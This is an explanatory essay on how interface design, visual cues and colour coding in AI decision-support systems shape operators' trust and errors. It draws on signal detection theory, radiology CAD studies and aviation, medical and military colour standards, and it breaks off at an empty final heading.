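# Interface Design, Colour and Operator Judgement in AI Decision-Support Systems

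## What happens between a model's score and an operator's decision

An AI decision-support system is software that gives information, predictions or recommendations to a person, called the operator, who makes the decision. Radiologists use such systems to find suspicious areas on a scan, and air-defence crews use them to sort aircraft from missiles. Operators see only the model's output, in a form that a designer chose, such as a box drawn on an image, a colour, a percentage, a ranked list or a sentence of advice. These design choices are part of human factors, the field between engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines. Many of its basic findings come from control rooms, cockpits and laboratory alarms older than today's AI.

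An indicator light misled operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve on the plant's second reactor opened when pressure rose, as it should have, but failed to close when pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for over two hours. The plant had added a control-panel light for this valve after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators thought it meant the valve was shut and "did not heed other indications".

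The light showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the staff inferred that the valve had closed. That inference is normally correct, so treating it as fact usually does no harm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) counts the missing position indicator among the root causes and remarks that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The mistake is easy to make even in hindsight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes in its accident summary that the instruments "indicated to the plant staff that the valve was closed". The staff believed this, but the light did not measure the valve's position.

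The commission blamed poor training and an inadequate emergency procedure as well as the light. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The crew also had evidence that the valve was open. The drain pipe below it was far too hot, but they attributed this to a small leak that had kept the pipe hot for some time. So the operators had one simple, wrong answer and several contrary signs that each took some work to interpret. An AI system that draws a box marked "threat" can put its operator in much the same position.

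### From score to decision

Suppose a scanner in a mailroom images a parcel and a model gives it a score of 0.62. Somebody has already decided what that score estimates. If the developers trained the model on parcels that inspectors had opened and labelled, the score measures how closely this parcel resembles the ones they called dangerous, which is close to measuring danger but not the same. The designers at Three Mile Island got the same kind of choice wrong when they wired a valve's indicator light to the command sent to the valve instead of to the valve itself.

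The score has no effect until the software compares it with a threshold. A parcel with a score of 0.62 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7, and the operator may never learn which threshold was used. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) point out in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that designers of safety systems usually set the threshold very low, to miss as few critical events as possible, and that most of the resulting alarms are false. The designer also decides how many categories the software sorts parcels into and what to call them. With only two categories and a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 look the same to the operator, a problem that alarms with several levels are meant to fix. The name matters too, because labelling the same parcel "threat", "check" or "not cleared" makes a different claim about it.

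The interface then displays the category as a visual mark. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, the mark was a horizontal bar that appeared under a picture one second after the picture did. The bar was either red with the words "Sort out" or green with the word "Pass". The designers could have changed its colour, wording, position or delay independently without affecting the system's accuracy.

The remaining steps fall to the operator, who must first notice the mark among everything else on the screen, so the layout and the number of simultaneous alerts matter. Then the operator has to interpret it. A red outline might mean that the model is very sure, that the contents would be very dangerous if the model were right, or only that someone should take a look. A legend, a stated error rate or an hour of training can clarify which is meant. Finally, the operator accepts or rejects the output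 by opening the parcel or letting it go. This decision also depends on the design of the controls, including how many clicks an override takes, which button the software preselects, and whether the operator must record a judgement before seeing the flag.

Each of these steps discards information. An operator cannot tell from a red outline that the score was 0.62, what the threshold was, or what the inspectors had in mind when they labelled the training parcels.

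### Following, ignoring and trusting

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong direction, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. One of its cases is the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people using the system's figures believed that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing, despite substantial evidence of a software fault. The system was not AI, and redesigning its screens would not have fixed the problem, because management contributed heavily to the failure. Kahn and colleagues treat the interface as one of several causes of automation bias, along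 with the user's experience and the organisation's rules.

Overreliance and underreliance are narrower terms, which apply once it is known whether the advice was right. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, as when a mailroom clerk evacuates the building over a box of candlesticks because the display outlined it in red. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a clerk lets through a parcel that the model had correctly flagged because the last ten flags were false.

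Two more terms describe how an operator responds to an alert or its absence, whether or not the system was right. Compliance means acting because the system has raised an alert, as when the clerk opens every flagged parcel. Reliance on silence, which the alarm literature calls simply "reliance", means not acting because the system has raised no alert, as when the clerk lets unmarked parcels pass without studying their images. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes the two as somewhat independent responses that different factors affect. In the first fatal American crash with Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver complied poorly with the alerts he got but relied heavily on the absence of any about the road ahead. Kahn and colleagues recount that he had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, and that he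 was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

An operator can follow a system every time without being biased. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who gets an alert that a milk container is empty and can either start the cleaning process or go and inspect the container. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels. If the operator also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997, so inspecting it would waste nearly all of that money. The sensor is so accurate that starting the cleaning is the best choice even when the operator suspects a false alert. An auditor who saw only the log, which would show a 100% acceptance rate, could not tell whether the operator was following the best policy or being negligent.

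Trust is an attitude towards a system, while acceptance is a decision to act on a particular output. An operator may distrust a system but accept its advice because the rules require it or because an override takes ten minutes of paperwork. Another may trust the system in general but reject a particular flag for good reasons. Questionnaires measure trust and logs record acceptance, so an improvement in one is only weak evidence about the other.

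### How much should a flag change the operator's mind?

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, treats the operator as having noisy evidence about each item. Threats produce stronger evidence on average than harmless items, but the two distributions of evidence overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Calling a threat a threat is a hit, and failing to is a miss. Calling a harmless item a threat is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection.

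Two quantities describe the operator. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations: at zero the operator is guessing, and at 2 or 3 the operator tells threats from harmless items well. The criterion is how much evidence the operator demands before saying "threat". One can express it as a likelihood ratio, β. An operator with β = 5 says "threat" only when the evidence is at least five times as probable under a threat as under a harmless item. Where p is the probability that an item is a threat, the criterion with the best average result is

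β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

β is higher when threats are rare and lower when misses carry a larger penalty. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, 40% of the items were defective. Participants earned one point for each correct answer, lost one for a false alarm and lost two for a miss. β was therefore (0.6/0.4) × (2/3) = 1, because the larger penalty for misses exactly offset the lower frequency of defects.

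Now take 1,000 items of which 50 are threats, and a system that flags 90% of the threats and 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless items | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flags, 45 (32%) are correct. The share is this low because harmless items outnumber threats by 19 to 1, so the 10% of harmless items wrongly flagged (95) outnumber the 90% of threats caught (45). Many people would expect a share nearer 90% from a system that catches 90% of threats.

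With equal payoffs, an operator without the system should use β = 950/50 = 19. An operator with the system should replace p with the updated probability. If the system raises a flag, the odds are 95 to 45 against a threat, and β falls to about 2.1. If it raises no flag, the odds are 855 to 5 against, and β rises to 171. Unequal payoffs would multiply both values of β by the same factor, so the ratio between them, 81 here, would stay the same. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) explains that the best size of this shift depends only on how well the aid separates threats from non-threats, not on the operator's own skill.

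The gain can be large. Suppose the operator examines every item with a sensitivity of 2, using evidence independent of the system's. Unaided, at β = 19, the operator finds about 16 of the 50 threats and raises about 6 false alarms. With a β of 2.1 for flagged items and 171 for unflagged ones, the same operator finds about 33 threats and raises about 8 false alarms. This large a change in criterion is justified because a threat is more likely when an item is flagged.

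Now suppose a designer replaces the thin grey outline round flagged items with a flashing red one. The model and the threshold stay the same, and a flag is still right 32% of the time. If the new outline makes the operator more willing to say "threat", so that β after a flag drops from 2.1 to 0.5, the operator finds about 41 of the 45 flagged threats and wrongly stops about 24 harmless items. This change comes from presentation alone, and whether it does harm depends on the operator's starting β. With equal payoffs and a starting β of 2.1, the new outline adds about eight errors, but it might have helped an operator who had been too sceptical of flags.

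There is evidence that such marks have an effect of their own. Meyer and Kuchar review two experiments with a simulated production task, in which a red or green light accompanied the information that participants had to judge. In some conditions the light was uncorrelated with the state of the system. Participants kept responding to it, although the best response was to ignore it. The colour may not be the only cause, since people probably assume that a warning light on a panel is there for a reason.

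A mark can change sensitivity as well as the criterion. In a 1977 experiment by Murrell, which Meyer and Kuchar also describe, participants searched for a longer line among 16 lines in four groups. A cue indicated either that a long line might be present or which group supposedly held it. Participants shifted their criterion in response to the cues, though by less than they should have. Only the location cue improved their performance, because knowing where to look let them gather better evidence.

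### How far people fall short

Pairing an operator with a yes-or-no aid can improve sensitivity less than one might hope. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that when both have a sensitivity of 1, the best combined value is about 1.3. If the operator stays at 1 and the aid drops to 0.5, the pair reaches about 1.08, so the aid adds very little. If the aid instead rises to 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, and the operator adds very little. These figures assume that operator and aid have independent information. Where both look at the same image, their errors will often coincide and the gain will be smaller still. The calculation also leaves out workload, and an aid that adds nothing to accuracy may still save effort.

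People usually perform below the ceiling because they move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar trace it through studies of visual inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection. Douer and Meyer measured it in 60 students who judged whether rectangles came from a long or a short population, with a red or green square as advice. Students with a sensitivity of 1, working with an aid whose sensitivity was 2.3, should have set their cutoffs after red and after green 3.9 standard deviations apart. They set them 2.0 apart, and their joint sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3. When the students were good and the aid was poor, they set the cutoffs 0.7 apart, which was correct.

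Wiczorek and Meyer compared the two kinds of error. Eighty students sorted intact from faulty products by the length of vertical bars, first alone and then with the red and green advice bar. Alone, they had a sensitivity of 1.79. Half then worked with an aid more sensitive than they were (2.6), and half with a less sensitive one (1.05). Within each half, some learned after every decision whether they had been right. The last column below shows the ceiling for these values, calculated with Meyer and Kuchar's approximation.

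| Aid | Aid alone | Joint, no feedback | Joint, with feedback | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the student | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.48 | 2.9 |
| Worse than the student | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.9 |

Without feedback, students with the good aid did not do significantly better than they had alone. They would have scored higher by always following it. Feedback closed most of the gap, but they still fell short of the aid's own sensitivity. With the poor aid, they did worse than with no aid, and feedback made no difference.

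Wiczorek and Meyer interpret the second result as excessive use of a bad system, but their figures allow another explanation. In theory, the cutoffs after red and after green should have differed by about 0.9 with the poor aid. The students' average shifts were fairly close to that, at about 0.7 without feedback and 1.1 with it, so giving the advice too much weight does not obviously explain the drop from 1.79 to 1.6. The students may have used the advice inconsistently from one item to the next, or looked less carefully at the bars once the advice was on the screen. If so, the presence of the aid contributed to the drop, and persuading operators to give its advice less weight would not fully reverse it.

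The experiment also supports the distinction between trust and acceptance. Feedback increased both compliance and reliance on silence, but ratings of trust did not change. Students who trusted their system more after training later relied more on its green bars (a correlation of 0.31), but they did not comply more with its red ones. Confidence in their own ability predicted neither. These results count against the idea Wiczorek and Meyer set out to test, that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves and follow whichever is stronger. They now suspect that the students treated the aid as a team-mate, and felt they should take some of its advice even if it was poor and contribute something themselves even if it was good. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it did not vary who was responsible for what.

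Half of the products in this experiment were faulty, so the students got plenty of practice with both colours. Operators who look for rare events get far less. In the 1,000-item example, the system stays silent on 860 items and is wrong about 5 of them, and an operator who relies on that silence may not discover any of the 5 errors.

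## Visual prominence and what operators overlook

The five unflagged threats in that example are still visible in the images, and a careful operator could find some of them. Whether the operator looks for them depends partly on the marks the system has put elsewhere on the screen.

### Why one red symbol stands out and thirty do not

Salience is how strongly a mark draws the eye because it differs from its surroundings. Psychologists measure it by adding items to a display and timing how long people take to find a target. In some displays the time grows with the number of items, which is called the set-size effect, and in others it stays the same. According to the usual interpretation, given by Carrasco and Yeshurun (1998), people who aren't slowed by extra items are taking in the whole display at once, before they direct attention to any part of it. If extra items do slow them, they are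 probably moving their attention from one item to the next.

An operator finds one red symbol among grey ones about as fast on a map of 50 symbols as on a map of 10. The same is true of one moving symbol among still ones, or one bright symbol among dim ones. These symbols stand out because they contrast with their neighbours, so each one stands out less as a designer highlights more of them. If 30 of the 50 symbols are red, an operator looking for the most dangerous one has 30 to check. The crew at Three Mile Island faced over 100 alarms, many of which would have been hard to miss on their own. Search also tends to slow down when only a combination of features identifies the target, as with a red square among red circles and grey squares.

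An aid that highlights fewer things can therefore be more helpful. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues that compared two aids for studying military scenes. One highlighted every person and vehicle. The other highlighted only the most relevant things, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the second aid. Because its highlights were both fewer and better chosen, the experiment does not show how much the number alone mattered.

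People also look at places that do not stand out at all, as drivers do when they check a mirror. The psychologist Christopher Wickens combined salience with three other influences in the SEEV model, whose name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is the operator's tendency to look at area A of the display. S is the area's salience, EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, EX is how strongly the operator expects to find something there, and V is how much the information there matters to the task. The lowercase letters are weights. To get area A's share of attention, one must divide its sum by the total for all areas.

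Suppose a radar screen has one red box near the centre and an unmarked aircraft in a corner, with each influence rated from 0 to 3 and all weights set to 1. The box might score 3 − 0 + 2 + 2 = 7 and the corner 0 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 3, so the box gets 70% of the operator's attention although the corner matters more. If the designer replaces the box with a thin grey outline, its salience falls from 3 to 1 and its share drops to 63%. If the box stays red but has been wrong so often that the operator expects nothing from it, its expectancy (EX) falls from 2 to 0 and its share also drops to 63%. A mark can draw attention away from the rest of the screen because it is bright or because the operator has learned to rely on it, and it may not be possible to tell which from a record of where the operator looked.

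### What a cue gains and what it costs

Marks that point to a target speed up search. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, put people in the middle of a room with 32 objects made of toy blocks and asked them to find one they had just seen. Participants wore a headset that drew images over their view of the room. The 24 people in the analysis took 10.2 seconds on average without help and 4.9 seconds with an arrow pointing to the object. A small map of the room cut the time to 6.7 seconds, but a picture of the object barely helped, at 9.2 seconds. Showing people where to look helped much more than reminding them what to look for, which agrees with Murrell's result for location cues. The cues were always right and the target was always in the room, so the experiment could show only the benefits of cues, not any harm from wrong ones.

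Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, also measured a drawback. Sixteen people, half of them military, sat in a small room whose walls showed hilly terrain and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow towards every tank and half of the mines, but none towards the soldiers or the other mines. Once the target came into view, the arrow turned into a reticle, a small frame showing that the system had located it. On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. The arrow never pointed to the device, but the researchers gave it more contrast with the terrain than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority.

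Participants found the cued mines much faster than the uncued ones, and they found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank. They also seem to have missed devices because they were rare. Even with no arrow on the display, participants missed 28% of the devices, although the device was the most visible and most important target.

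The 19-point difference is an uncertain measure of the arrow's effect, because each trial ended with the first report. A participant who reported the tank could no longer find the device, so the figures show which target people reported first and may be little guide to what they would have found with more time. Tanks and soldiers also look different, and if the tank was easier to see, participants would have ended more trials early by reporting it, even without an arrow.

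Participants told friend from foe less accurately when the reticle sat on top of the target than when it stayed at a fixed place on the display. They had to judge by the direction in which the tank or soldier faced. Yeh and colleagues had warned that a reticle over the target could hide the details a scout needs to examine.

The same group then studied the cue's position in *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999). Two of its members, Yeh and Wickens, went on to vary the cue's reliability. Their *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000) had 16 military personnel search for camouflaged targets while doing a second task with the terrain, and half of them steered through the scene themselves. *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality* (2001) examined how the cue's reliability and the image's realism affected attention and trust. In Warden and colleagues'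 summary, the series found that cues drawn over the scene worked better than cues on a separate display below it, but people missed some small uncued targets, a drawback smaller than the benefit. Cues that were sometimes wrong also helped less.

Warden and colleagues attribute that drawback to clutter, because symbols drawn over a scene make small things behind them harder to see. Clutter is a third explanation, alongside brightness and learned trust, and would apply even to an operator who distrusted the cue and could easily look away from it.

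### Marks on medical images

Radiologists have worked for decades with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms typically contain a cancer, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *The message matters* gives an estimate that radiologists miss 20–40% of cancers at the first screening. Marks that help them catch some of these missed cancers could save lives, even if the marks have side effects.

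*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) summarises a 2012 eye-tracking study in which Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe looked for the side effects. In a task that imitated CAD, a red circle sometimes surrounded a target and sometimes a harmless item. When it surrounded a harmless item, observers were more likely to miss a target elsewhere in the display. When marks were present, observers also looked at less of the display but did not answer any faster, which suggests that they spent about the same time on a smaller area.

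Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested six practising radiologists on 90 chest radiographs, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The radiologists decided for each image whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same images in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. The researchers had invented the AI's answers, labelling four cancers "normal" and eight cancer-free images "abnormal", and giving the right answer for the other 78. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious region whenever the AI's answer was "abnormal". The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis because they had seen through the cover story.

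| Session | Cancers missed where the AI said "normal" | Unnecessary follow-ups where the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI without box, result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI without box, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI with box, result kept on file | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists had recognised nearly all of the four cancers unaided, so wrong advice made them miss cancers they could see. These images had no box that could have distracted them, only the word "Normal" in the corner, which the experimenter also read aloud. Misses increased even though the session with AI came second, when practice should have reduced them. An earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, found a similar effect. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using it said that cancer was present, compared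 with 46% of readers working without it.

The evidence that the box helped is much weaker. Five radiologists reading four images make 20 readings per session, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the suspicious images save radiologists effort that they can spend on the images without a box. That is possible, but practice would produce the same result. Each cancer patient's image had only one lesion, so the study could not show whether a box round one lesion makes radiologists overlook a second.

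Marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) do not always shorten a reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reported on an eye-tracking study of CT colonography, in which radiologists look for polyps on scans of the colon. The study found that CAD drew the radiologists' eyes to the polyps sooner, but that they took longer over the scans.

None of these percentages applies directly to a 2026 AI product. Bernstein and colleagues ran their sessions between September 2020 and January 2022, using simulated answers about as accurate as those of published systems at the time. A better detector would mislead radiologists on fewer images, but they might also check less and so miss more of the cancers it failed to mark.

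### Distraction or sensible trust?

Neglecting unmarked items can be reasonable. If a system marks nearly every threat, an operator with limited time should give most of it to the marked items, because this catches more threats overall even if the operator occasionally misses an unmarked one. On this view, the experiments on cues found a worthwhile trade-off, but the reports of them describe only the misses.

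Moher and colleagues tested this with 163 people, nearly all of them online. Each image showed 12 rotated letters behind a grey haze that imitated breast tissue. The letters were all Ls, except that a third of the images included one T. One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle round one letter on every image with a T and on half of the images without one. In one of these groups the circle marked the T on 75% of the images that had one, and in the other on 25%. The circle looked the same in both groups, and the instructions included nothing about how accurate it was.

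| | No circles | Circle right 25% of the time | Circle right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T when circled | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found the T when the circle was elsewhere | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| Found the T overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Time to answer "no T", with a circle on an L | 4.4 s | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

Only people who had learned that the circle was usually right gave up early and missed a T elsewhere. The unreliable circle caused almost no loss, although people still used it, since they found a circled T more often and faster than the group without circles did. The circle's red colour therefore doesn't explain the loss, because it would have harmed both groups about equally. For people without circles, the first column of times covers the same images with no mark on them.

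People in the reliable group had some reason to stop searching earlier. Once they had checked the circled letter and found an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20%, compared with 43% in the unreliable group and 33% for people who had no circles. Overall, the reliable group found 15 percentage points more targets than the group without circles, with no significant increase in false alarms.

Trust does not explain everything, however. In the reliable group, people gave up slightly sooner on images with a circle (3.3 seconds) than on images without one (3.5 seconds), even though images without a circle never contained a T. They did not know this, but by their own estimates of the odds, they should also have searched longer when there was a circle. The difference is small, and the circle may simply have helped them start sooner.

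Moher and colleagues also describe two results that suggest people cannot easily control some distraction. In an earlier experiment by Moher, a bright item that was never the target still made people stop early and miss more targets. When Kunar and Watson told people to ignore CAD-like marks, the marks misled them less but still had some influence. So prominence has an effect of its own, but for marks that carry useful information, learned trust probably accounts for most of the loss.

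Whether such trust is sensible depends on how serious a miss would be and what the system can detect. The reliable group saved about a second per image, which may be worthwhile in a baggage queue but is not worth a missed cancer. The arrow in the terrain experiment provided evidence only about tanks, so its accuracy gave participants no reason to stop looking for nuclear devices.

Moher and colleagues varied only the accuracy of the mark. An experiment that separated the explanations would also vary its brightness on the same images. If people miss more unmarked targets as the mark becomes more accurate, and a faint mark has the same effect as a flashing one, trust is the cause. If they miss more as the mark gets brighter, even when they know its position is random, distraction is the cause. Raising the penalty for a miss would also test whether people are limiting their effort, because those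 who are should then search longer. To test for clutter, the designer could replace the mark with a written location beside the image.

Eye tracking would help show why people miss a target. Two of the measures in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* are how much of the image people cover and how long their eyes rest on the target. People who never looked at the missed target stopped too early or searched in the wrong place. If they looked straight at it and moved on, the search wasn't the problem, and a less prominent mark might not help.

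### Cues that respond to the operator's gaze

A system that tracks the operator's gaze can reserve prominent marks for things the operator has missed. Jei and colleagues tried this with 25 students, most of them in military training, who each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy. The students watched three large wall displays and used a tabletop screen to redirect drones and to reroute or halt the convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. When a drone was lost or the convoy entered a threat range, the software showed a warning message, a colour change or a blinking box, but only if the student did not look at the relevant area within three seconds.

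Each student did one mission with the cues and one without, and the researchers called them away twice in each to do another task. The score combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), the time taken (35%) and the reporting of late air strikes (15%). Students scored significantly higher with the cues, but the gain appeared only among those who did the mission without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both missions.

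Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone. Students who began unaided had both practice and cues in their second mission, so the two benefits added up. For students who began with the cues, practice helped the later, unaided mission and could have offset the benefit of the cues. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task, as Jei and colleagues acknowledge. Testing separate groups with and without cues would distinguish between these explanations.

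The cues did not significantly speed up the students' first decision after an interruption, and 88% of the students reported not noticing them. Jei and colleagues see this as an advantage, because prominent warnings often annoy people, but it is also harder to be sure how the cues improved the scores if most students didn't notice them. The simulation always knew what had happened, so the students never met a false cue, and the experiment cannot show what they would have overlooked while following one.

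Other attempts to use gaze have failed. People often forget where they have already searched, so Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, marked the searched areas on the screen to draw attention to the rest. This did not help, and there was also no benefit in the experiments in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. The marks probably failed because they did not show where the target was, whereas a warning about a lost drone shows the commander that something has happened and where to look. Addleman and Störmer (2026), in *Cue informativeness modulates attention benefits for both target and distractor cueing*, likewise note that advance information about a target helps people more than information about the items to ignore.

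## What colours mean to operators

Colour can affect an operator in three ways. It can make a mark easier to notice. It can carry a meaning that the operator has learned, such as "enemy" or "act now". It may also change the operator's mood, sense of urgency or judgement regardless of what it stands for, as some psychologists believe red does.

These effects are hard to separate because designers often use red for all three. Operators may respond faster to red boxes than to blue ones because the red contrasts more with the background, because they have learned that red means danger, or because the hue itself makes people hurry.

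### Three official colour codes

A colour code assigns a fixed meaning to each colour on a display. On an airliner's flight deck, the colour of an alert shows how soon the crew must act. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) requires red for warnings, which call for an immediate response; amber or yellow for cautions, which call for immediate awareness and a later response; and any colour except red or green for advisories, which call mainly for awareness.

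A colour keeps its meaning only if designers limit its other uses. *FAA Updating Flight Crew Alerting Standards* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2009) reports that the FAA wanted to limit the use of red, amber and yellow for purposes other than alerting because it could cause errors. Under the final rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, such uses "must be limited and must not adversely affect flightcrew alerting". Weather, terrain and traffic displays may still use these colours, as the trade magazine FlightGlobal noted. A pilot can therefore see red used for a storm on one screen and for an engine fire on another.

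Medical alarms combine colour with flashing to show priority. ISO (1992) set three levels. A red light flashing about twice a second signals an emergency that needs an immediate response. A yellow light flashing about once every two seconds signals an abnormal condition that needs a prompt response, and a steady yellow light signals a change to be aware of. The amended edition of its replacement, IEC 60601-1-8 (IEC, *Medical electrical equipment*, 2020), keeps this scheme but also allows cyan for the lowest priority.

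Military map symbols use colour to show identity. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) assigns blue to friends, red to hostile forces, green to neutrals and yellow to unknowns. The Department of the Army's manual *Military Symbols*, based on the revised *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), keeps these four colours.

Each colour covers more than its label suggests. In the 2014 standard, red also covers suspects, which are only potentially hostile, and friendly forces playing the enemy in an exercise. Blue includes assumed friends, and yellow includes objects that nobody has yet tried to identify. Even a confirmed hostile symbol "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage".

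| Colour | Airliner alerts | Medical alarms (1992) | Military map symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Warning | Emergency | Hostile or suspect |
| Amber or yellow | Caution | Abnormal condition or change of status | Unknown or not yet assessed |
| Green | Not allowed for advisories | Not used | Neutral |
| Blue or cyan | Allowed for advisories | Not used | Friend or assumed friend |

On a flight deck, yellow means that something is wrong, but on a military map it marks an unidentified object. Red indicates urgency to a pilot or nurse, but on the map it identifies an object as hostile. A hostile supply truck 200 kilometres away is therefore red, while two friendly aircraft about to collide are both blue.

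The meaning of green varies just as much. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* reserves green lights in helicopters for safe operation. On army maps, green can mark obstacles as well as neutral forces, and at least one US Army colour scheme has used it for friendly units.

### When a system colours its own guess

Suppose a model gives an unidentified aircraft a 60% probability of being hostile, and the software draws it as a red hostile symbol. The same symbol nearby marks an aircraft that a crew has identified from several sources. The operator has learned to treat red symbols as the result of an identification process, and nothing on the screen shows that one of them is a model's guess.

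Experience may not correct this. Suppose the screen shows 40 red symbols. Crews identified 30 of them, all correctly, and the model labelled the other 10, six of them correctly. Overall, 90% of the red symbols are correct. An operator who learns only this average will trust the crews' identifications slightly too little and the model's far too much.

In the military standard, red has never meant that an object is certainly hostile, since it covers suspects too. The outline of the symbol's frame distinguishes suspects from hostiles, but users can also reduce symbols to coloured dots, which makes a suspect, a hostile and a friend playing the enemy look the same. The standard gives the example of a user who shows friends as dots and potential threats as full symbols. That reduces clutter, but if a model mistakes an enemy aircraft for a friend, the operator sees only a dot for the aircraft that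 most needs checking.

The model's uncertainty can also disappear when one system passes a symbol to another. The standard encodes each symbol as 20 digits, sometimes with 10 more. The basic 20 include digits for identity, status and type, but none for a probability. A headquarters that receives only this code would see an ordinary hostile symbol and could not tell that it was based on a score of 0.6.

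The standard offers some ways to show where information came from. The letters "MAN" inside a symbol mean that an operator created it by hand. A text label can rate the source's reliability from A to F and the report's credibility from 1 to 6, so "C3" means a fairly reliable source and a possibly true report. Designers could mark a model's identifications in a similar way, or keep them yellow until a person confirms them. But labels add clutter, and a crew with only seconds to respond might overlook a real missile among the yellow symbols.

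According to the consultancy Johner Institute, the medical alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8 does not cover systems that only provide advice or information, although calling an alarm an "alert" does not exempt it. A program that outlines a possible tumour may therefore use red without following the standard's colour code for alarms. But hospital staff who see and hear alarms all day may read the red outline as urgent when the designer only meant to show them where to look.

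These risks follow from how the codes work, but experiments are needed to measure how large they are. Researchers could show operators the same model output in standard colours and in a colour with no agreed meaning, and count how often they check the evidence in each case. The simulated production task, in which red and green lights carried no information, suggests that learned meanings may be hard to set aside.

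### When colour works better than shape or text

Richard Christ's 1975 review in *Human Factors* compared colour with other codes across 42 studies published between 1952 and 1973. The studies covered search tasks, in which people looked for items of a certain kind among others, and identification tasks, in which they had to say what an item was.

Colour helped most in search tasks, provided the target had its own colour and people knew that colour in advance. In identification tasks, people were generally more accurate with colours than with sizes, shapes or levels of brightness, but less accurate than with letters and digits. People can reliably tell apart only a limited number of colours, which research in the 1950s put at six to ten. Letters and digits provide many more distinct labels, which people already know.

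Christ also found that irrelevant variation in colour could make people worse at identifying items by shape. If an AI system shows vehicle type by shape and the model's confidence by colour, the colours would help an operator review the least certain identifications, but could hinder one who is looking for tanks.

*Color versus shape coding in information displays* (Smith and Thomas, 1964) was one of the early studies that helped give colour its good reputation. Eight people counted the items of a given colour or shape on displays of 20, 60 or 100 items. They were faster and more accurate with a five-colour code than with any of three shape codes. Duijnhouwer and Zwaga (1984) put coded measuring points on a diagram of an oil distillation plant. People again searched better with colour than with shape, but they identified items slightly better by shape. This differs from Christ's general finding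 on identification, perhaps because the results depend so much on which shapes and colours an experimenter chooses.

Some of colour's advantage may also come from brightness. Swan and Perlman, in *Color versus Texture Coding to Improve Visual Search Performance*, found that coloured borders sped up search compared with no coding. Perlman and Swan (1994) later found that colour, texture and density performed about equally well, and attributed this to their use of colours with equal brightness and saturation. A designer who replaces dark grey with bright red changes both hue and brightness, so faster searches would not show which one helped.

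### Colour and trust in a self-driving car

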